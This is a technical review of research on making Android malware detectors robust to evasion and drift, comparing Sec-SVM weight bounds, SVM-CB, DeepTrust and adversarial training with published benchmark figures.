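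Evasion is harder when the attacker's substitute detector is a poor match for the real one. REPLICANT's average success rate was 96.6% when the two matched and 78.8% across all combinations, including those with different algorithms, feature sets and training years. APG's rates were 77.7% and 65.2%. These figures are averages for all seven detectors, so they don't show how much of the difference, if any, came from Sec-SVM's bounds.

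McFadden and colleagues calculated each attack's success from the features that every modification was known to add, without rebuilding the apps. Their results therefore don't account for apps that would fail to build or stop working. Tests by Scano and colleagues suggest that this can be a large share when code is transplanted. Unexpected side effects could also change some verdicts. However, all the apps that Scano and colleagues built with the repaired transplantation program still evaded Sec-SVM.

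### When the attacker can see the score

The protection against weaker attacks may disappear if attackers can see the detector's score. Scano and colleagues gave AdvDroidZero the real detector's score and let it submit each app up to 40 times. They ran it on 100 malicious apps from each of two collections. The older collection was the same as in the perfect-knowledge test, and the newer one contained training apps from 2017 to 2019 and test apps from 2020 to 2022. In these experiments, the SVM and Sec-SVM used all available features instead of 10,000.

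| Attack and collection | SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero, older apps | 84% | 89% |
| AdvDroidZero, newer apps | 31% | 33% |
| DroidBreaker, older apps | 94% | 96% |
| DroidBreaker, newer apps | 96% | 95% |

AdvDroidZero did at least as well against Sec-SVM as against the SVM. Where it did slightly better against Sec-SVM, the difference could be due to chance, since each collection had only 100 apps, but there is no sign of the 20-point disadvantage that McFadden and colleagues found. DroidBreaker's success rates were also almost the same against both detectors, and it came close to its final success rates within ten submissions.

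The success rates in the table include apps that no longer worked properly. Scano and colleagues estimated the share of malware that would evade detection and still work by multiplying each success rate by the share of tested apps that passed their checks. For AdvDroidZero on the older apps, this gives 48% for the SVM and 51% for Sec-SVM. For DroidBreaker, the estimates are 86% and 88%. The estimates use the same pass rate for both detectors, so they would miss any additional damage caused by evading Sec-SVM.

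Access to the real score may explain why the two studies' results differ. Each useful modification lowers Sec-SVM's score only slightly, but an attacker who sees the score can detect that drop and build on it. An attacker who receives only verdicts learns nothing until the modifications' combined effect is large enough to change the label. The studies also used different apps, modifications and limits on submissions, so they don't prove this explanation. If it is correct, a defender who uses weight bounds should return only verdicts, since showing the score would help even a weak attacker find the many small changes needed to evade a bounded-weight classifier.

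## How much detection is lost when nobody attacks?

In published comparisons, bounding the weights lowers detection by anywhere from a slight amount to about 20 percentage points. The largest drop comes from a comparison that did not fix the false positive rate. In the 2017 tests, which fixed it at 1%, Sec-SVM and the ordinary SVM had similar detection rates. Both lose much more detection if nobody retrains them as apps change.

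### Where the loss comes from

One rare feature can determine how an ordinary SVM classifies an app. Suppose 20 malicious apps in the training data contact a server that no benign app contacts, and would score −1 on their other features alone. The SVM can give the server's hostname a weight of 2, which raises all 20 scores to 1, the target for malware. With C = 1, this lowers the total hinge loss by 40 and adds only 2 to the penalty on squared weights. If the weight is capped at 0.5, the apps score −0.5 and are classified as benign unless other features add at least 0.5.

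Drebin has many features that may occur in only a few apps. Of the 10,000 features that Demontis and colleagues used, 3,777 were network addresses.

Training can raise the weights of features that the 20 apps share with benign apps, such as common permissions, to make up the missing score. But this also raises the scores of benign apps. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the defender may then have to raise the cut-off, which can cause the detector to miss other malware.

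Tight bounds have this effect across the whole feature list, because they give substantial weights to many features that an ordinary SVM would nearly ignore. Such features often occur together. For example, one advertising library might add a dozen of them to an app. If each had a weight of +0.1, they would raise a benign app's score by 1.2, enough to turn a score of −1 into a false alarm.

Bounds can also improve detection of new apps, for example by limiting the weight of a hostname that appeared in three malicious training apps by chance.

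### A slight loss at a fixed false positive rate

In the 2017 tests, MCS-SVM detected more than 96% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. MCS-SVM also detected the most malware, again more than 96%, when Demontis and colleagues kept the same training data but took the test malware from the MalGenome and Contagio archives.

The manifest-only Sec-SVM did much worse, but weight bounds can't explain most of that loss, since the full Sec-SVM also had them.

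MCS-SVM shows that a detector can have a smaller maximum weight than an ordinary SVM without losing detection. Averaging 50 SVMs cancels some of the chance patterns that each one learns from its own sample of apps and features. But MCS-SVM's weights were probably much less even than Sec-SVM's, so its result doesn't show that very even weights would also preserve detection.

Demontis and colleagues gave detection far more importance than security when they chose Sec-SVM's bounds, which helped keep its loss of detection small. This doesn't directly limit the loss compared with the ordinary SVM, because even the loosest bounds they tried kept all weights between −1 and 1, while the ordinary SVM's largest weight averaged about 2.5.

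### A gap of 20 points at a cut-off of zero

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM on a set that included 5,952 malicious apps. The SVM detected 5,330 of them (89.5%), and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69.0%). Sec-SVM therefore missed 1,844, about three times as many as the SVM's 622.

This gap arose even though the weight limit was chosen so that the AUC would fall by at most 2%. Detection at a low false positive rate can fall a lot even when the AUC falls only a little.

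Suppose two detectors each score ten malicious and 100 benign apps. The AUC is the share of the 1,000 malicious-benign pairs in which the malicious app scores higher. With detector A, nine malicious apps score above all the benign ones, and the tenth scores above only 60 of them. Detector B gives the same ranking, except that two of the nine fall below three benign apps.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
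|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps that score above all benign apps | 9 | 7 |
| Malicious apps that score below three benign apps | 0 | 2 |
| Malicious apps that score below 40 benign apps | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | 90% | 70% |

A 1% false positive rate allows one benign app to exceed the cut-off. The two malicious apps that fell below three benign apps therefore go undetected. Detection drops by 20 percentage points, but only six of the 1,000 pairs change order, so the AUC drops by 0.006.

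Another problem with the comparison by Pierazzi and colleagues is that it used a cut-off of zero for both detectors, which can have different false positive rates at that cut-off. Suppose the SVM's rate was 1% and Sec-SVM's was 0.3%. Lowering Sec-SVM's cut-off until its rate also reached 1% might raise its detection rate from 69% to 84%, narrowing the gap from 20.5 points to about 5.5. If Sec-SVM instead had the higher false positive rate at zero, matching the rates would widen the gap.

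Fewer false alarms seem more likely, because malware made up only about 10% of the data. Suppose tight bounds prevent the detector from telling one malicious app apart from nine benign ones, so all ten get the same score z. For scores between −1 and 1, their total hinge loss is

(1 − z) + 9(1 + z) = 10 + 8z

Training lowers this loss by moving z down to −1. The detector then misses the malicious app but raises no false alarm for the benign ones. If the bounds make many such groups harder to separate, they will push malware below zero more often than they push benign apps above it. A lower cut-off could catch some of that malware, provided the malware still scores above most benign apps. Nobody appears to have tested whether this explains the 2020 result.

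Pierazzi and colleagues say that poor convergence also contributed to the gap, so the bounds account for only part of it. The result is a reason for caution about this particular Sec-SVM at its default cut-off, but not a good estimate of how much detection is lost to weight bounds in general.

### A loss of three points in F1

McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from one year and tested them on later apps. They used F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms in one number:

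F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malicious apps detected, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of malicious apps missed. F1 is 100% if the detector makes no mistakes and 0% if it detects no malware. With the Drebin features, the ordinary SVM had an F1 of 81.7% in the first test month and Sec-SVM had 78.7%.

A three-point loss in F1 can come from catching less malware, raising more false alarms, or both. Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps, the same 10% share of malware as the paper's dataset. A detector that catches 750 malicious apps and raises 86 false alarms has an F1 of 81.7%. Its F1 falls to 78.7% if it raises the same number of false alarms but catches only 705 malicious apps, a 4.5-point drop in detection rate. F1 falls by the same amount if the detector still catches 750 but raises 156 false alarms, nearly twice as many.

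The three studies also differ in their data and weight limits:

| | Demontis and colleagues | Pierazzi and colleagues | McFadden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limits | Probably −0.1 and 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.2 for both signs | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Scanners needed to label an app malware | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of malware | 4.4% | About 10% | About 10% |
| Test apps | Random split | Random split | Later than the training apps |
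| Measure | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at a cut-off of zero | F1 in the first month |
| SVM | Slightly below MCS-SVM | 89.5% | 81.7% |
| Sec-SVM | Slightly below MCS-SVM | 69.0% | 78.7% |

The number of scanners matters because malware that many scanners flag tends to be easier to detect. McFadden and colleagues tested seven classifiers with three feature sets. On average, the classifiers missed 35.6% of the malware from their training year when a malware label required at least two scanners, and 15.6% when it required at least four. The SVM's drop from 89.5% in one study to 81.7% in another therefore doesn't show that newer malware is harder to detect, and the two studies also use different measures. The useful comparison is between the SVM and Sec-SVM within each study.

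The 2017 result is the best evidence of how much detection is lost by bounding the weights at a low false positive rate, but the apps are old. The 2026 result suggests that the loss can also be moderate on recent apps, although the false positive rate wasn't held fixed. Anyone deploying Sec-SVM would still need to measure the loss on their own apps, with both detectors set to the same false positive rate.

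### Both detectors age badly

Random splits hide the effect of drift, the change in benign apps and malware over time. To measure it, researchers train a detector on older apps and test it month by month on newer ones, without retraining. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) proposed summarising the results as the area under the curve over time in *Tesseract*, a framework for evaluating malware detectors. For F1 over N months, the area is

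AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (F1(k) + F1(k + 1)) / 2

where the sum runs from month 1 to month N − 1. Each term is the average of two neighbouring months, so the result is close to the average F1 over the whole period. For monthly values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the averages of neighbouring months are 65%, 40% and 25%, and the area is 43.3%.

McFadden and colleagues calculated this area over three years for seven classifiers without adversarial training. They averaged the results over two training years and ten random splits.

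| Classifier | F1 in the first month | Area under F1 over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 81.7% | 25.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7% | 24.7% |
| Random forest | 83.3% | 23.5% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 80.9% | 23.9% |
| HCC (neural network) | 82.3% | 28.6% |
| DRMD (neural network) | 76.8% | 36.0% |

For both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, the three-year value is less than a third of the first-month F1. The two classifiers differ by only 1.1 points, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Bounding all the weights equally neither protected Sec-SVM from drift nor made it age much faster. First-month F1 also predicted ageing poorly, since DRMD had the lowest F1 in the first month but the highest value over three years.

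Missed malware accounts for much of the decline. Classifiers trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024, averaged over the seven classifiers and three feature sets.

Retraining made a much larger difference than weight bounds. When McFadden and colleagues updated each classifier every month with the newly labelled 400 apps it was least certain about, the average three-year value rose from 26.7% to 49.8%. This requires reliable labels for those apps every month, and performance still remains far below its initial level.

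Even weights may not slow the detector's ageing. They ensure that losing one feature lowers a score only slightly, but with drift, new malware may lack dozens of features that the detector associates with malware, and their small weights can add up to a large drop. Equal bounds also treat stable and changing features alike, so they may make the detector rely more on an unstable feature that the ordinary SVM nearly ignored.

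### Bounding only the features that drift

*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) presents SVM-CB (short for "custom bounds"), a classifier that bounds only the weights of features that are likely to make detection worse over time.

To find these features, they looked at why the average malware score changes. If pⱼ(t) is the share of malware in month t that has feature j, the average score is

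b + Σ wⱼ pⱼ(t)

The weights and bias stay fixed, so the average can change only if the shares change. For each feature, Angioni and colleagues fitted a straight line to its monthly shares in the training malware and took the slope mⱼ. They then multiplied the slope by the feature's weight in an ordinary SVM:

δⱼ = wⱼ · mⱼ

δⱼ is the feature's temporal stability, or T-stability. It estimates how much the feature raises or lowers the average malware score each month. A negative value means the feature contributes to the decline.

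The table gives five of the unstable features they found.

| Feature | Weight | Monthly change in its share of malware | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACKAGE_ADDED intent | 0.703 | −3.2 points | −0.0224 |
| Address of Google's home page | −0.437 | +4.9 points | −0.0213 |
| USER_PRESENT intent | 0.803 | −2.6 points | −0.0212 |
| Use of the DES cipher | 0.489 | −1.8 points | −0.0089 |
| An address of Facebook's Graph service | −0.597 | +1.5 points | −0.0088 |

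Some of these features, such as the DES cipher, point to malware but are disappearing from it. Others, such as Google's address, point to benign apps but are becoming more common in malware. Angioni and colleagues suggest that malware authors are deliberately dropping suspicious features and adding harmless-looking ones. The trends are consistent with this, but they could also reflect changes in the software libraries that all developers use.

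A bound slows the decline in malware scores by reducing the weight. If PACKAGE_ADDED keeps its weight of 0.703 and its share continues to fall at the same rate, the decline in its share lowers the average malware score by about 0.27 over a year. With a weight of 0.2, the average falls by only about 0.08. But reducing the weight immediately takes 0.5 off the score of malware with this feature, unless training raises other weights to compensate.

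Angioni and colleagues used the same collection of 2014–2016 apps as Melis and colleagues, but split it by date. They trained the detectors on the apps from 2014, using 465,608 features, and tested them on the apps from 2015 and 2016. The ordinary SVM's average score for benign apps stayed nearly constant over the test period, but its average score for malware fell steadily and dropped below zero after about ten months.

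About 100 features accounted for most of the decline, so Angioni and colleagues selected the 100 features with the most negative T-stability and trained a new classifier by gradient descent. After each step, they clipped the weights of those features to between −r and r and left all other weights free. They trained two versions, with r = 0.8 and r = 0.2. They chose these limits and the number of features by judgement, and suggested that an automatic method might find better ones.

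### Lower detection at first, slower decline later

The ordinary SVM's detection rate started highest, at 76.4%, but fell to 28.8% by month 16 and then rose to 45.3% in month 21. SVM-CB with the looser limit of 0.8 started at 69.4% and declined more slowly, to 43.2% in month 22. With the stricter limit of 0.2, it started below 70% and mostly stayed between 50% and 60% before dropping to 35.8% in month 22.

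The monthly figures are noisy. Month 22 had only 81 malicious apps, so each app changes the detection rate by 1.2 points. Angioni and colleagues disregarded the last two months because they contained even fewer apps. The stricter version's long, fairly stable stretch is therefore better evidence than its final drop.

These detection rates weren't measured at a fixed false positive rate, but Angioni and colleagues also calculated the AUC for false positive rates up to 5%. This avoids much of the problem with the full AUC, although it still averages over rates that may be too high for an app store. The ordinary SVM again started ahead and fell below both versions of SVM-CB at around month 10. The stricter version was the most stable. On these data, a defender who retrained every few months would probably have done better with the ordinary SVM, while SVM-CB was better if retraining was rare.

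The bounds may not explain all of SVM-CB's slower decline. Angioni and colleagues list 20 of the unstable features, and only two had weights above 0.8 in absolute value in the ordinary SVM. The looser limit would therefore have changed few of the listed weights, yet SVM-CB with that limit still started seven points lower than the ordinary SVM and aged more slowly. The training methods also differed, as the objective they give for SVM-CB contains only the hinge loss, without the usual penalty on squared weights. Training SVM-CB without clipping would show how much difference the bounds made.

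The case for the stricter limit is stronger, since 19 of the 20 listed weights exceeded 0.2. But a feature's trend during 2014 may not continue in 2015, and other unstable features may gain weight when training compensates for the bounds. Angioni and colleagues also acknowledge that T-stability depends on the classifier and dataset, and that they have not shown that the selected features cause the decline.

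SVM-CB is not a substitute for Sec-SVM against evasion. It leaves more than 465,000 weights unbounded, so an attacker may still find a few features with large weights. Angioni and colleagues tested its detection of malware over time but did not test it against attacks.

### Drift makes evasion easier

Drift can also weaken the protection that bounds give against an attacker. To evade detection, an attacker must make K > s/c changes, where s is the app's score and c is the largest absolute weight. If c is 0.5, an attacker must make at least three changes to malware that scores 1.2. If a newer version has lost a few suspicious features and scores only 0.4, one change may be enough, even with the same weights.

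McFadden and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on newer test malware, even though they attacked only malware that every classifier had detected. Across all their combinations of target and substitute detectors, their REPLICANT attack succeeded against 70.0% of malware from the target's training year, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. These averages cover all seven classifiers, so they don't show how quickly Sec-SVM's protection weakened. Falling scores are a plausible explanation for the rise, though newer malware may also differ in other ways that help the attacker.

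*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines the same problem over a longer period, using apps from 2008 to 2020. Its features include permissions, intents, and counts of system calls recorded while the apps ran. The experiments used a simple linear classifier to choose changes to the feature vectors, then tested whether those changes also fooled seven other models, none of which was a linear classifier with bounded weights.

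Accuracy fell as the gap between training and test years grew, both with and without attacks. Attack success rose in some settings, particularly with permissions and intents and with FGSM, an attack that uses the substitute classifier's gradient. Retraining on all the apps collected so far reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it. The results show that the models became more sensitive to changed features, but because the attacks did not produce modified apps, they don't show that working malware would evade the models equally often.

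## How does bounding weights compare with adversarial training and newer defences?

Adversarial training, which retrains a detector on malware altered to evade it, can protect far better than bounding weights if later attacks resemble those used in training. Sec-SVM's weight bounds give less protection, but they hold regardless of the attack. A public benchmark has compared Sec-SVM with newer defences, and separate experiments have applied adversarial training to Sec-SVM.

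### The ELSA benchmark

In *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues invited researchers to enter detectors in a contest at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The contest is part of the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU project, and has separate tracks for feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and drift. ELSA's *android detectors*, a collection of code for entrants, includes Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines. Two of the four organisers, Demontis and Biggio, had helped develop Sec-SVM.

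ELSA provides 75,000 training apps from 2017 to 2019. The attack tracks use 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious test apps from January 2020 to June 2022, and detectors must keep their false positive rate at or below 1%. An app counts as malware if at least ten antivirus scanners flag it and as benign if none does. The studies in the previous section required between two and five scanners, so this benchmark probably leaves out more hard-to-detect malware.

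According to *DeepTrust*, both attacks use a genetic algorithm. It starts with many candidate sets of changes, keeps those that lower the detector's score most, then combines and randomly alters them to make new candidates. ELSA's rules give the feature-space attacker full knowledge of the model, but the algorithm uses only the scores. Against a linear detector, an attacker who ranked the features by weight could lower the score further with the same number of changes.

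In the problem-space track, the program modifies the apps themselves, for example by adding a permission or disguising the name of one of the malware's own screens. It discards any change that causes an error when it rebuilds the app. This check is weaker than running the app, so some of the modified malware may no longer work.

### Sec-SVM in the feature-space track

The table gives detection rates from *DeepTrust*. DeepTrust's developers tested the random forest and the weakly trained network, which were not contest entries, for comparison.

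| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Neural network with weak adversarial training | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
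| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected about two percentage points less malware than Drebin and raised 22 false alarms to Drebin's 18. After 25 changes, it detected 187 of the 1,250 malicious apps, while Drebin detected six. The bounds helped, but four fifths of the malware that Sec-SVM had caught before the changes now evaded it.

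The network with mild adversarial training had the same false positive rate as Sec-SVM and almost the same detection rates with and without attacks. On this benchmark, bounding the weights of a linear classifier therefore worked about as well as mildly adversarially training a neural network.

DeepTrust did much better than both. Some of its lead may come from using nearly all of the permitted false positive rate, while Sec-SVM used less than half. Lowering Sec-SVM's cut-off until it also raised 49 false alarms would make the comparison fairer. Sec-SVM would then detect more malware, but would probably not close the 28-point gap at 25 changes.

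SVM-CB, which limits only the weights of features that drift, offered little protection. *DeepTrust* lists identical results for versions with limits of 0.8 and 0.2, but their scores differ slightly in the drift track, so one row may be a copying error.

### A different ranking in the problem-space track

C-PCT (Continual-Positive Congruent Training), a neural network that had done badly in the feature-space track, was the best official entry in the problem-space track. When its developers update the network with new apps, they train it to match the previous version's outputs only where those were correct. This is meant to avoid losing old detections during an update, not to resist evasion.

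| Detector | Before the attack | After the attack | Detected malware that then evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.3% | 3.8% | 95.1% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.9% | 93.5% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 39.5% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% | 0.8% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming the attack never made a detector catch malware it had previously missed. DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track, but its developers ran the same test.

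*DeepTrust* reports its margin over C-PCT as "up to 217%" in the introduction but 117% in the results. Its detection rate of 77.68% is 2.17 times C-PCT's 35.84%, so 217% is the ratio and 117% is the increase. The 266% margin over Sec-SVM in the feature-space track is correctly given as an increase, since DeepTrust's 19.92% is 3.66 times Sec-SVM's 5.44%.

The two neural networks succeeded partly because the attack was weak. C-PCT detected almost nothing after 100 changes to feature vectors, and DeepTrust lost nearly half its detections after 25. Vectors that evade them therefore exist for most malware, but the problem-space program either could not produce suitable apps or did not find the right changes. More precise tools, such as DroidBreaker, may do better.

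### Drift favours the ordinary SVM

The drift track uses four test sets of 25,000 apps each and ranks detectors by the area under the curve of F1 over time. Drebin came first with 79.3%, followed by DeepTrust with 78.2% and Sec-SVM with 77.1%. Both versions of SVM-CB scored about 76%, although it was designed to age more slowly. C-PCT scored 61.6%.

These values are far higher than the areas of about 25% that McFadden and colleagues found for the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, but the two sets of values are not comparable because the scanner requirements, apps and test periods differ. In both studies, though, Sec-SVM was only slightly worse than the ordinary SVM.

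### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

DeepTrust combines two neural networks with the same structure but different adversarial training. Each gives an app a score between 0 and 1. During training, an attack changes up to 100 features per app for the first network and up to 75 for the second. The first network also learns from softened labels, which average the true label and a random forest's prediction.

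DeepTrust checks the networks in a fixed order:

1. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, the app is malware.
2. Otherwise, if the second network's score is at least 0.5, the app is malware.
3. Otherwise, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps examines the second network's internal representation of the app. If its output is at least 0.5, DeepTrust uses the second network's score, so the app is benign.
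4. Otherwise, the first network decides, this time with a cut-off of 0.5.

An attacker must get past both networks. An app that scores below 0.5 on both passes every step, so using the first network again in the last step does not add a third network to evade, although the DeepTrust paper argues that it forces the attacker to adapt a third time.

They also tested the effect of the sequence by combining one adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. After 25 changes, the adversarially trained network alone detected 31.4% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. The sequence detected 40.1%, with a false positive rate of 1.7%, while averaging the two networks' scores detected 21.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Part of the difference in detection comes from how readily each system flags apps. The sequence flags an app if either network does, which also causes more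 false alarms.

### Attacks that were not adapted to DeepTrust

The sequence can mislead an attacker who sees only one score. Suppose malware scores 0.80 on the first network and 0.95 on the second, and DeepTrust reports 0.80. If a change lowers the first score to 0.76 and leaves the second alone, DeepTrust reports the second network's 0.95 instead. The genetic algorithm favours changes that lower the reported score, so it would treat this useful change as harmful.

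An attacker who knew DeepTrust's design could look for changes that lower both networks' scores, which neither benchmark attack does. DeepTrust's developers also chose its training settings partly by measuring detection after 25, 50 and 100 feature changes on validation apps, which helped them prepare for the feature-space track. Its results on that track are strong evidence that it resists the attack used there, but an attack designed for DeepTrust might succeed much more often.

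*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) overturned similar results for other defences by using a stronger attack. This feature-space attack was designed for yes/no features and had full knowledge of the eight neural-network detectors it targeted. The most robust detector, PAD-SMA, had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 earlier attacks with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack evaded it in 36.3% of cases with fewer than ten changes, 89.8% with up to 50, and 94.6% without a limit.

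Two other adversarially trained networks resisted small numbers of changes but failed in 99.5% and 96.6% of cases when the number was unlimited. Four networks with an added detector for suspicious modifications did worse, failing more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes and every time with 20.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's results illustrate an advantage of linear models, although they don't show how a linear detector would compare. Ranking a linear model's features by weight already gives the attacker the best set of changes, so a cleverer search couldn't do more damage. With a neural network, a high detection rate after an attack may only mean that the attack missed a weakness.

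### Adversarial training of a linear detector

Adversarial training can also change a linear detector's weights. If D is the largest drop in score that the assumed attacker can cause, the worst-case hinge loss for a malicious app x is

max(0, 1 − f(x) + D)

Training can reduce this loss by raising the app's original score or by shrinking the weights the attacker exploits. FDROP minimises this kind of loss for deleted features, whereas Sec-SVM limits the weights directly.

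When an attacker inserts pieces of code that each contain several features, the best combination is harder to find. Researchers therefore run an attack, label the resulting samples as malware, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier.

In the toy detector from the first section, adding MediaPlayer.start() to the malware lowers its score from 1.2 to 0.4. If the defender then trains on this attacked version with C = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the weight of MediaPlayer.start() moves from −0.8 to −0.62. Other weights and the bias change too, and the attacked app's score rises to 0.79.

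But playing media now lowers a benign app's score by less, and the higher bias raises every app's score. A linear detector has only one weight per feature, so it cannot let MediaPlayer.start() lower the scores of some apps without also lowering those of suspicious ones. A neural network can learn to make a feature's effect depend on the app's other features.

### Training on a broad or a narrow attack

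McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors with 15 rounds of adversarial training on the Drebin features. They compared training on REPLICANT, their attack that learns by trial and error, with training on APG, which greedily picks the code with the largest effect. In each round, they attacked the current detector, added the evasive samples to the training set and retrained. The attackers had full access to the detector, and the test malware came from the two years after the training period.

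In the table, the success rates are the share of initially detected malware that evaded the hardened detector. The brackets give the change in F1 compared with the same detector without adversarial training.

| Detector and training attack | REPLICANT succeeds | APG succeeds | First-month F1 | Area under F1, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, trained on REPLICANT | 9.8% | 10.1% | 73.7% (−8.0) | 25.0% (−0.8) |
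| Sec-SVM, trained on REPLICANT | 8.9% | 9.3% | 60.8% (−17.9) | 32.2% (+7.5) |
| SVM, trained on APG | 99.9% | 100.0% | 80.7% (−1.0) | 25.7% (−0.1) |
| Sec-SVM, trained on APG | 48.4% | 49.3% | 68.3% (−10.4) | 28.9% (+4.2) |

The bounds made almost no difference to robustness after training on REPLICANT, but roughly halved the attacks' success after training on APG. Training on APG did not protect the ordinary SVM even against APG.

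McFadden and colleagues explain that APG concentrates on a few modifications in each round, while REPLICANT tries many different sequences as it learns. The bounds probably help with APG because they prevent the SVM from shrinking the weights behind the latest attack while keeping large weights elsewhere for the next one to exploit. The ordinary SVM's F1 also fell by only one point, which suggests that training on APG had little effect on that classifier.

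Sec-SVM's extra robustness came with a drop in first-month F1 of at least ten points, whichever attack was used for training, and its F1 had started three points below the ordinary SVM's. After training on REPLICANT, a random forest lost only 1.5 points of first-month F1, falling to 81.8%, and the two attacks succeeded against it in only 1.9% and 3.7% of cases. DeepDrebin, a neural network, lost no F1, and the attacks succeeded in 7.2% and 17.2% of cases. Defenders who can use a non-linear detector may therefore get similar or better robustness without Sec-SVM's drop in F1.

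### Sec-SVM's better score over three years

Adversarial training raised Sec-SVM's three-year score from 24.7% to 32.2%, while the ordinary SVM's score hardly changed. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the adversarial samples act as new malware variants and help most detectors generalise as apps change over time.

A detector can also raise its F1 by flagging more apps, both malicious and benign. Suppose it tests 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps several years after training, catches 50 of the malicious ones and raises 45 false alarms. Its F1 is 9.1%. If it instead catches 300 and raises 900 false alarms, its F1 is 27.3%, even though its false positive rate has risen from 0.5% to 10%. Sec-SVM's improvement could come from better recognition of new malware, from flagging more apps overall, or from both. Comparing detection rates at a fixed false positive rate would distinguish these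 explanations.

### When attackers gain new modifications

Robustness from adversarial training can disappear when attackers gain modifications that were not used in training. McFadden and colleagues tested this by adversarially training the detectors with half of the available modifications, then gradually giving the attacker the rest.

REPLICANT succeeded in 8.7% of cases against detectors trained on REPLICANT when it had the same half of the set as the defender, and in 91.3% when it had the full set. Against detectors trained on APG, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. These figures are averages across all seven detectors, so they don't show whether Sec-SVM's weight bounds slowed the decline in robustness.

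Ordinary retraining can also reduce robustness. When McFadden and colleagues updated the hardened detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps, the average success rate of a fixed REPLICANT attacker with full knowledge of the original detector rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training on each month's malware kept it at 0.6%, with almost no loss of F1 over time. But the attacker did not adapt to the updates, and one that did might succeed more often. The defender must also keep the malware and simulated attacks up to date.

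### Why the training attack matters for linear models

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, reached similar conclusions with an ordinary linear SVM, decision trees and neural networks. They generated attacked samples during training and tested the detectors with two realistic attacks, EvadeDroid and the greedy transplantation attack of Pierazzi and colleagues.

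The table gives their results for the linear SVM with Drebin features, when attacks could change up to 100 features. Training used one of three attacks. PGD and JSMA use gradients to change the feature vector without checking whether a real app could have the resulting features. PGD produces samples that the detector misclassifies with more confidence. Greedy transplantation uses only modifications that are possible in real apps. The last two columns give the percentage-point gain in the share of attacked malware detected.

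| Training attack | F1 without an attack | Gain against greedy transplantation | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | – | – |
| PGD | 72.6% | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| JSMA | 82.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Greedy transplantation | 85.1% | 9.7 | 0.6 |

Adversarial training gave the SVM much protection only when it used PGD samples, and this lowered F1 by 13.5 points. Training on greedy transplantation lowered F1 by one point but gave little protection, as McFadden and colleagues also found with APG. Greedy transplantation is therefore a poor choice for training a linear detector, even though its samples are more realistic than PGD's.

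A neural network achieved a better balance between F1 and detection of attacked malware. When Bostani and colleagues trained it on JSMA attacks with up to 50 changes, its F1 stayed at about 89%, and its detection of attacked malware rose by 59.3 points against greedy transplantation and 48.4 points against EvadeDroid.

They advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the training attack makes few changes or produces low-confidence misclassifications. Following this advice limits the loss of F1 but doesn't necessarily make the detector robust. JSMA produces the low-confidence samples they recommend, yet training on them barely helped the linear SVM on Drebin features.

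The effect of adversarial training also depends on the features. With RAMDA, a much smaller feature set, training the linear SVM on greedy transplantation raised detection of the same attack by 35.1 points and lowered F1 by only 0.4 points. But the SVM's F1 before this training was 71.3%, about 15 points lower than with Drebin features.

Adversarial training can also be slow. Bostani and colleagues report that realistic attacks take more than 200 seconds to produce one sample. Calculating the effects of modifications in advance reduces this to about one second, but one pass through the training data for a neural network can still take 15 hours. PGD and JSMA take less than a tenth of a second per sample. Sec-SVM adds only a clipping step to ordinary training, although choosing its bounds may require several training runs.

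### Guarantees, costs and assumptions

The approaches require a defender to make different assumptions about future attacks. In the table, s is an app's score and c is the largest absolute weight in a linear detector.

| Approach | Guarantee against feature changes | Training cost | Effect on detection without an attack | Dependence on an assumed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
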